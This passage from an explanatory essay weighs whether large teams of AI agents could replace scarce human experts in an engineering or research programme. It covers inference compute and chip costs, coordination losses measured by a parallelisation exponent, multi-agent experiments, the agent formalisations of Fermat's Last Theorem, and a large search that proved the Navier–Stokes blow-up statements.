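The estimate for OpenAI assumes that every token takes the same amount of computation to produce. In practice, a token takes more computation when the model has to take more text into account, and research agents often work with a lot of text, including papers, code, test results and their own earlier notes.

During inference, a model first processes its whole input at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with a stored record of the input and the answer so far.

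Operators run hundreds of requests at once because the chips can fetch the model's parameters once and use them for many users. However, each user needs a separate record of their text, which grows with the text's length. With long inputs, the chips spend more time moving these records and can produce fewer tokens.

Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model roughly as capable as GPT-5. It assumed that the model ran on all the newest Nvidia chips in existence at the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of total AI computing power. Epoch also adjusted its theoretical model to match 111 real tests. The last two columns below apply the METR rates to Epoch's results.

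| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Workers at 8 million tokens a day | Workers at 800,000 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 220 million | 2.2 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 65 million | 650 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 5 million | 54 million |

The same chips supply 40 times fewer workers when each request carries 128,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000. An average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens, but long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. A programme whose agents had to keep the design of a whole rocket in their input would get a number of workers near the bottom of the table, or below it. Better software can reduce this loss, for example by compressing the stored record, as Kimi K2.6 already does.

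### Chips and prices in late 2026

The supply of chips has grown greatly since Epoch AI's first estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between inference and research. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, 0.6 million.

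These five had only a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, although not all of them were running yet. It forecasts that OpenAI's computing power would grow about fourfold again in 2026.

If everything else in the original estimate had stayed the same, OpenAI's seven million workers would have become about 13 million by the end of 2025 and about 50 million by the end of 2026. But newer models differ in size and in the number of tokens they need for a task. Even so, the growth in chips is faster than the 2.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse use in their argument.

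This fourfold growth may not last. Companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's supply, sustaining the growth would require that spending to more than double every year. The group thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

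Token prices have fallen. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, cost $8 and $40, according to Business Today, and customers could pay double for text up to 2.5 times as fast. The cost per finished task, which matters more, has also fallen. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the company's statement that Opus 5.5 cut this cost by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

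Meanwhile, the chips became more expensive to rent. From January to October 2026, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rent for a B200 at $9.52 an hour by late November.

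Token prices can fall while chip rents rise because developers keep finding ways to get more text from each chip, and because some of them charge far more than their costs. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the computing used to serve its customers.

IBTimes UK's *Actually Online Right Now* reports that contract rental prices for two of Nvidia's most advanced products fell 10% in November. Musk replied that only small blocks of chips were getting cheaper, while large, well-connected blocks were becoming more expensive. Many independent agents can run on small blocks, but training a large model requires large, well-connected ones.

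### Whether compute is abundant

Compute looks abundant for a single engineering programme. At METR's highest rate of tokens per worker, matching the roughly 2,000 contractors' employees at Los Alamos would take 16 billion tokens a day. That is less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI thought OpenAI was producing in 2025. At the same rate, Apollo's 400,000 people would convert to about a sixth of OpenAI's estimated output, although agents could not have done most of their jobs.

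The cost would also be manageable. Epoch AI calculates that $300 a day, the most that some Apple engineers can reportedly spend on AI, buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the input they need. At that rate of $60 per million output tokens, a researcher-equivalent would cost between $48 and $480 a day. The lower figure is a small fraction of an engineer's daily pay, and the higher one is not far below it. Running 2,000 researcher-equivalents for 250 days a year would cost between $24 million and $240 million a year.

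Compute is scarcer when many users want it at once. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens roughly tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it is based partly on the number of tokens companies served, which their chips limit. By October, growth in demand at Google looked closer to the growth in world capacity. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that customers' use of its models through software had grown more than fourfold in a year. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that Google had limited capacity for its new Gemini 4 Argon model.

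AI developers have to divide their chips between serving customers, training new models and running experiments. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had.

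The conflict affects daily operations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited customers' use during peak hours and, according to one source, scheduled training around those hours to save money. Musk wanted to rent other companies' chips to run his Grok model so that he could use his own mainly for training.

The computation behind Epoch AI's estimate of seven million workers was therefore already in use, mostly to answer ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could have used those chips for research only by turning customers away or taking chips from training. An outside programme would have to pay more for the chips than they are worth in these uses. It would also have to plan ahead, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it and usually pays more for anything at short notice.

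How much computation a programme can get also depends on where it is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts China's supply of domestic AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million and demand at well over 5 million. American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, so a Chinese programme could not make up the difference simply by paying more.

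Research teams also use compute for much more than agents. The head of a research group at Nvidia said that the group's compute costs far more than its staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a team cannot treat compute as a cheap replacement for staff, because it already spends most of its budget on compute.

### Tasks the count leaves out

All these numbers apply only to tasks AI can do, which is their main limitation. The METR rates, for example, come from tasks that GPT-5 could complete. If a model always fails a task, no number of tokens matches an hour of human work on it, so the number of researcher-equivalents is zero.

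An average over a whole job can obscure the tasks that agents cannot do. Suppose that agents can do 70% of the work of a 100-person design team, measured in hours, and none of the rest. Seventy people's worth of tokens would replace seventy people, but the team would still need the other thirty, however many more researcher-equivalents it bought. If the remaining work consisted of routine meetings, the programme could easily hire for it, but if it consisted of judging which design would survive a launch, the original shortage of experts would remain.

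The limit moves as models improve, which makes the case for substitution stronger than the averages suggest. Because trained models are so easy to copy, a developer whose model learns a new kind of work can soon have it done on every suitable chip. The first model to manage a difficult task may need so many tokens that few copies can run, but later models usually need fewer. The supply of researcher-equivalents for a task can therefore stay at zero for years while the stock of chips multiplies, then reach the millions soon after a model learns to do it. Epoch AI also expects AI to perform some tasks that no human could, and a count of human equivalents would be too low for those.

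## What is gained by adding more agents

A thousand researcher-equivalents do a thousand times the work of one only if they do not slow one another down. They nearly meet this condition when each has a separate job. For example, when Anthropic looks for flaws in open-source software, it can give each agent a different file to search, so an extra agent does not slow the others. But the parts of a rocket or a long proof depend on one another, and on such jobs ten workers rarely do ten times the work of one.

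### Where the extra effort goes

Teams waste some of their effort on duplicate work. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them each set up a separate version of the code to work on and named it "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive. More than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. Human engineers differ in training and experience, so a team of them would probably have made more varied choices.

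Communication also takes effort. A team of ten has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk, and a team of 1,000 has 499,500. A team can avoid most of these conversations by sending everything through a leader, but members may then fail to pass on something important. Anthropic tested how well agents share what they know by having groups of four choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts given to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

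Some steps have to wait for others, however many workers there are. When Los Alamos simulated an implosion, each time step started from the results of the one before. More machines could have run more simulations at once, but no simulation could have started its fiftieth step before finishing its forty-ninth. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that such steps limit how much extra workers can speed up a job. If a share s of the job must happen in sequence and N workers can divide the rest perfectly, they finish 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker. If s is 5%, then 1,000 workers are 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast.

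Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers take up the time of the experienced staff who train them, managers have to divide the work again, and everyone has more people to keep informed.

Agents avoid part of this overhead, because a new agent can read a project's notes in minutes without a colleague to explain them. But every agent has to read them, and chips produce far fewer tokens when each agent has a long input. A large team in which every agent reads everything would therefore be expensive.

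Agents also run into conflicts when they change the same code. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build fantasy games for 12 hours at a time. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished game fell steeply as the teams grew. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high share of its changes accepted while its agents really shared code. All the games were bad, but coordination improved quickly from one generation of models to the next.

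### The parallelisation exponent

Economists who study research combine all these losses, which they call "stepping on toes", in a single number, the parallelisation exponent λ (lambda). They assume that N workers make progress N to the power λ times as fast as one. Doubling the number of workers therefore doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0. Charles Jones used this formula in a well-known 1995 model of growth.

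If λ is 0.6, 1,000 agents work 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times as fast as one. Each works for one sixty-third as long as a single agent would, so together they use 1,000/63, or about 16, times as many agent-hours. In general, N agents work N^λ times as fast as one and use N^(1−λ) times as many agent-hours.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the agent-hours | 4.0 times as fast, 2.5 times the agent-hours | 5.0 times as fast, 2.0 times the agent-hours |
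| 100 | 10 times as fast, 10 times the agent-hours | 16 times as fast, 6.3 times the agent-hours | 25 times as fast, 4.0 times the agent-hours |
| 1,000 | 32 times as fast, 32 times the agent-hours | 63 times as fast, 16 times the agent-hours | 126 times as fast, 7.9 times the agent-hours |
| 10,000 | 100 times as fast, 100 times the agent-hours | 251 times as fast, 40 times the agent-hours | 631 times as fast, 16 times the agent-hours |

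Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimated in 2026 that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for large teams of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI quotes his view that this closely matches economists' estimates for teams of people. If so, copies of a model lose about as much to duplication and coordination as people do, even though they can exchange messages instantly and don't need sleep.

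Ord's range leaves the speed of large teams very uncertain, since 1,000 agents would be anywhere from 32 to 126 times as fast as one. A power law also assumes that the losses keep growing at the same rate, however large the team. If part of the job must be done in sequence, the gains eventually stop, so a value of λ that fits small teams will overestimate the speed of very large ones.

At a value near 0.6, progress on any single problem grows much more slowly than the number of agents. If Epoch AI's estimated seven million digital workers all worked on the same problem, they would make progress about 13,000 times as fast as one of them. The 25-fold yearly growth in the "AI population" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would speed up work on one problem about sevenfold a year, if the agents did not improve. A programme with many separate problems loses less, because it can put a different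 team on each.

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume much smaller losses. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam points out that in an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which is a λ of 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, an exponent of about 1.4, which means each added researcher would contribute more than the last. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the researchers would make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

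For an engineering programme, the losses from adding agents mostly mean that finishing sooner costs more. A design study that takes one agent 1,000 days would cost between $48,000 and $480,000, at the $48 to $480 a day calculated earlier for a researcher-equivalent. With a λ of 0.6, 1,000 agents would finish it in about 16 days, but the cost would rise to between $760,000 and $7.6 million. The extra cost might be worthwhile for an urgent programme. The Manhattan Project similarly paid more for speed when it built several kinds of uranium plant at once.

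Running each agent faster also saves time, and it requires no extra coordination. Anthropic's customers can pay double to run an agent 2.5 times as fast. To get the same gain in speed by adding agents, a programme with a λ of 0.6 would need 4.6 times as many agents and 1.8 times the agent-hours, so the two methods cost about the same. If λ were 0.5, adding agents would raise the total cost to 2.5 times the original, and the faster service would be cheaper. A person who already works full time can't double their speed for double the pay, so this option gives AI labour an advantage over human labour on work that must happen in sequence.

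### Faster results or better ones

λ describes how much sooner a team reaches a result that one worker could also reach. It does not tell a programme whether a large team can solve a problem that would defeat a single agent however long it worked.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, suggests that extra agents mainly save time. According to Understanding AI, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and larger teams added much less. Teams of 100 did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when given longer. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, thinks 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as the 10,000 that the company used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

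Results like these lead Naam to doubt that millions or billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. In the clearest tests of larger teams, each tenfold increase in agents improved the quality of the results by no more than the previous one had. Even if output grew as the 0.2 power of the number of agents, doubling it would take 32 times as many agents, and at the 0.1 power it would take 1,024 times as many. The tests involved far fewer than a million agents, however, and Naam would like more data.

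In a paper released on 17 September 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found evidence that teams of agents can outperform single agents that have plenty of time and resources. The teams scored higher on some benchmarks and completed one task that the single agent never finished. They helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way. According to Understanding AI's description of the paper, it covers only a few examples.

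*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) adds 12 more tasks and separates the effect of teamwork from the effect of making more attempts. It compares the best result from 100 agents working independently with the best result from ten teams of ten. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average score was 27% higher. The gap was largest on tasks where single agents rarely succeeded. One of these was the formalisation of Carleson's theorem, a difficult result about building functions out of simple waves. The best independent agent scored 19.0 out of 100 on it, and the best team scored 54.8. On such tasks, teamwork can improve the result as well as speed up the work.

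Larger teams sometimes did worse. On four of the tasks, the experimenters also put all the agents into one team. The team's score rose unevenly as it grew, then fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, much as Brooks would have predicted, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

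Small separate teams probably work well because each needs little communication and a mistake in one cannot mislead the rest. Someone must then pick the best result, which is easy on a benchmark with automatic scoring. But a programme with ten competing engine designs might have to build several to find out which was best.

### Whether teamwork is worth its cost

Teams often beat single agents partly because they use more compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes an early example from 2025. One agent planned a search and sent several others to look for information. This system did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal tests, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance, so teamwork itself can explain much less.

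*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) controls for this by allowing a team and a single agent the same number of calls to the model. Across 134 simulated household tasks, the team had no reliable advantage. It matched the single agent's 73.9% success rate only when it had two to three times as much compute. Household tasks are short and leave little to divide, so this result probably applies less to something like a long formalisation, but it is still a reason not to use a team for every job.

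Teams can also be slower than a single agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent handed parts of a programming task to four or five workers. The teams scored higher than one agent but took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long when the lead waited for its workers to finish. Letting the lead continue without waiting saved time, but it lowered the score by about six points when the guidance on how to work was minimal. These teams gained quality but lost speed, the opposite of what the Opus 5.5 tests suggest, so the effect of extra agents depends on the task and on how the team works.

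One of Anthropic's tests on software flaws shows how hard it is to compare cooperating and independent agents fairly. The company gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that searched independently found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. They found only 12 of the same flaws, which is a good reason to use both.

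Dividing a job among agents can also save compute. Anthropic explains that in the 2025 search system, each agent read its own share of the material and passed on only the most important parts. Each agent could therefore work with a shorter input than a single agent reading everything, and shorter inputs let the same chips generate far more text. On a large design job that divides cleanly, this saving may be enough to offset the compute needed for coordination.

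### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

The most fully documented example of agents working together on a large technical job is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed this around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. In this case, that meant translating the proof, and much of the mathematics it relies on, into a programming language called Lean.

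Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort to do this since 2024, with a five-year grant of £1 million. Mathematicians expected it to take years. In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude did it in 11 days, and the company published the proof in September.

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but according to Anthropic they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code, still came from these attempts.

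The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, credits the platform to Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Peng also works at Anthropic and led the attempt on Fermat.

Prove2Me kept a shared graph of mathematical statements that linked each statement to the smaller ones that would together prove it. An agent that found a statement too hard could split it into parts, and other agents could then find the unproved parts and choose one. Because the graph stored the proof's structure and progress, no agent had to hold the whole proof in its input. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse results instead of proving them again. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing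 the same text, and Lean could check the files faster.

Dividing the work this way removes much of the waiting. An agent can show that a theorem follows from three smaller statements before anyone has proved them, because Lean requires only that they be stated exactly. Engineers can likewise design an engine around a pump that does not exist yet, but they take a greater risk, because the finished pump may not meet its specification.

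In mathematics, the equivalent of a bad specification is a false intermediate statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, for example, one agent pointed out an error in another's reasoning about a family of functions. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped its planned approach.

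The team had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 30,300 by the end, so it worked considerably faster in the second half of the run. It also worked faster than it forecast. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, but they proved the last part that evening. People occasionally commented on priorities, saying for example that Mazur's theorem should be "done soon", but they wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the final goal.

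The finished proof uses about 29,500 of the theorems and runs to 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics it builds on. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, which converts to between 3 and 30 years of one person's work at METR's rates for software tasks.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that six billion tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. This is well below Buzzard's £1 million grant, but the two sums cover different work. The $300,000 excludes the cost of Anthropic's staff and of developing Prove2Me. Buzzard's grant covers adding basic number theory to Mathlib and writing a guide for exploring a more modern version of the proof, neither of which Claude did. Claude's agents also adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects, including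 Buzzard's.

The Next Web treats the coordination platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. That is probably a little too strong, since Anthropic also mentions a new system for running the agents. The episode is still good evidence that a team's organisation can matter as much as its size. Before the change, adding agents would probably have increased the confusion.

### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

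In November Anthropic reported a second run, in which a much larger team of 1,000 agents formalised the theorem again in 28.7 hours (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). They used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was one-seventh as long. They had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to direct them.

Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. It gave them a shared database and let them decide how to use it. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs had stopped or needed restarting when memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

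The Russian technology site iXBT describes the run in more detail in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for assigning tasks and sharing plans, notes and finished work. It then divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17, one for each of the 60 statements on Anthropic's list. After about 27 minutes they had proved three. The lead put aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, the helpers gradually began to create and claim smaller tasks without waiting for the lead.

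The Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends, delayed the project's completion. One agent had put the chance of completing this part at less than 1%. Once almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, three-quarters of the team. They broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks, in a tree up to ten levels deep, and finished after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later. So many agents could work usefully on one obstacle because they had found a way to divide it.

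The two runs don't give a precise value for λ, because Anthropic describes the first team only as "dozens" of agents. The second team finished about nine times as fast. If the first team had 50 agents, the second was 20 times as large, which gives a λ of 0.74. With 25 agents in the first team, λ would be 0.60, and with 90, 0.92.

But this calculation assumes that only the number of agents changed. The second team also had a newer model, an early version of Fable 5.2, and a head start, because Anthropic supplied the 59 intermediate results to aim for, the definitions used in those results, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. Working without Prove2Me and Peng's guidance may have slowed the second team down, but nobody has measured by how much.

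Judging by the number of tokens, the better model and the head start probably made a large difference. With a λ of 0.74, a team 20 times as large should need about twice as many agent-hours for the same job, and would normally write more text in total. Instead, the second team wrote a third as much as the first. If the job had shrunk to a third of its size, the extra agents would account for only a threefold gain in speed, and λ would be about 0.37. This calculation is rough because tokens are an imperfect measure of the size of a job, but it shows that the two runs are compatible with values of λ well below and well above Ord's range.

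A proper measurement would require running teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents several times each, with the same model and starting material. The result would still apply only to formalisation, which is unusually easy to divide and has a program that checks every piece. A team designing a rocket would probably have a lower λ, because a change to one part can force changes in many others.

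## Whether search can replace insight

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had Wiles's proof to follow, but a programme with no working idea has to find one first. The simplest way to use computing power for this is generate-and-test, which produces many candidate solutions, tests each one and keeps any that pass. Nobody has to understand in advance why a candidate will work. If the method were good enough, a programme could make up for a lack of insight by testing more candidates.

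If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 1 billion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

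If each attempt independently has a small probability p of success, making 1/p attempts gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, and making three times as many raises it to 95%. An attempt that uses a million tokens costs $50 at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. A thousand such attempts would cost $50,000, which any large programme could afford. A billion would cost $50 billion, about a sixth of the cost of Apollo in today's money.

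### How much an insight is worth

An insight raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If aircraft engineers discover why their wings keep breaking, and can therefore rule out 999 of every 1,000 designs without losing any good ones, p becomes 1,000 times larger. Without the discovery, they would need 1,000 times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^b + t. Here b is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert work out the proof alone, and t is the time the expert would need to finish it with those hints. The first term is 2^b because an expert without the hints could still try every possible string of b bits.

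A 10-bit hint saves about 1,000 attempts, and a 30-bit hint saves about a billion. On this measure, extra computing power makes up for missing insight very slowly. Even the 25-fold yearly growth in the "AI population" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would replace fewer than five more bits of hint each year. The measure is informal, and Gowers notes that some hints are short but so surprising that an expert would be unlikely to try them.

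Search takes far fewer attempts when parts of a solution can be tested separately. A lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 30 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. Similarly, guessing a 30-bit hint takes about 3,000 attempts instead of a billion if it splits into three 10-bit hints that the expert can test one at a time. This is often possible in mathematics, because agents can prove the smaller statements in a proof one by one. Engineers can test a rocket engine's pump on its own, but some faults appear only when the whole engine runs.

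### When every attempt fails for the same reason

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and attempts by copies of one model usually are not. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, averaged over many problems. If every problem is equally hard for it, 1,000 attempts at any one problem have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But the average would be the same if the model solved 1% of the problems in a tenth of its attempts and could never solve the rest. Then 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen problem would have only a 1% chance of producing a success, and making a million attempts would not raise that chance.

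In late 2025, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, came across a blind spot of this kind while giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2 batches of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to word the request so that the problem seemed easier than it was. Rewriting the request probably achieved more than running the original thousands more times would have.

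People share blind spots too, and a programme can guard against them by choosing attempts that would fail for different reasons. If each of the Manhattan Project's three methods of enriching uranium had had an independent 50% chance of working, there would have been an 87.5% chance that at least one worked. But all three would have been useless if uranium-235 had proved unsuitable for a bomb, so making plutonium gave more protection than a fourth enrichment method could have.

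### Computation against human knowledge

The best-known argument from history for relying on computation is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helped at first, he says, but held researchers back as computing became cheaper. Many chess researchers tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching an enormous number of positions. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

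Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation. Learning matters in Go because the game has far too many positions for any computer to try them all. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned to recognise promising moves, and concentrated its search on those. DeepMind had used computation before the search began to raise the chance that each move tried would be a good one. The history therefore supports using computation for training as well as for brute-force search, because training can partly replace insight.

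A common reply to Sutton is that people still chose the methods that scaled. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a version of this argument in "A Better Lesson" (2019), where he pointed out that the networks behind modern image recognition contain a human idea: an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton's examples are also methods that succeeded. Researchers have proposed many general methods, and some failed even with more computation.

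Once somebody has found a method that improves with computation, adding computation often works better than adding expert knowledge by hand. But in Sutton's examples, people found those methods. Chess and Go also have exact rules, so a program can play millions of practice games and know who won each one. A programme building a new kind of reactor has nothing comparable to practise on.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

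OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the most expensive well-documented search for a mathematical proof. The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous matter instead of separate molecules. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blow-up".

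In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. The official description lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force acting on it always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a fluid can break down even when its starting motion and the force on it are smooth. A and C concern a fluid that fills infinite space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats in every direction.

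OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching long and thin, and it speeds up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite. The hard part was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, without putting in an infinite force by hand. Several terms in the equations must grow without limit and still cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. The proof meets the Clay Institute's terms, but it does not show what happens to a fluid with no force on it.

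The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. They had been training a new model for four days. They used it to run agents on every open Millennium problem and some easier problems, and gave the agents tools to run code and a stored copy of the internet. The staff assigned statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. This reduced the risk that every group would overlook the same possibility, since a team that expects the equations to behave well may never look seriously for a breakdown.

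One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down with no outside force, which surprised OpenAI's staff. The company then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

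The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Euler run took about 50 of those hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

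Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of $6.5 million from public prices. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million. The Euler run was far cheaper, costing between $40,000 and $90,000 at those prices if its agents wrote at the same rate as the others.

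This was not 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's staff chose the target, used an easier problem as a stepping stone and moved ideas between groups, all of which would have raised p. The rumours may also have helped, because hearing that someone else has solved a problem suggests that the search is worthwhile. Willison compares them to rumours of a software bug, which are now enough to send agents looking for it.

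### The human work behind the proof

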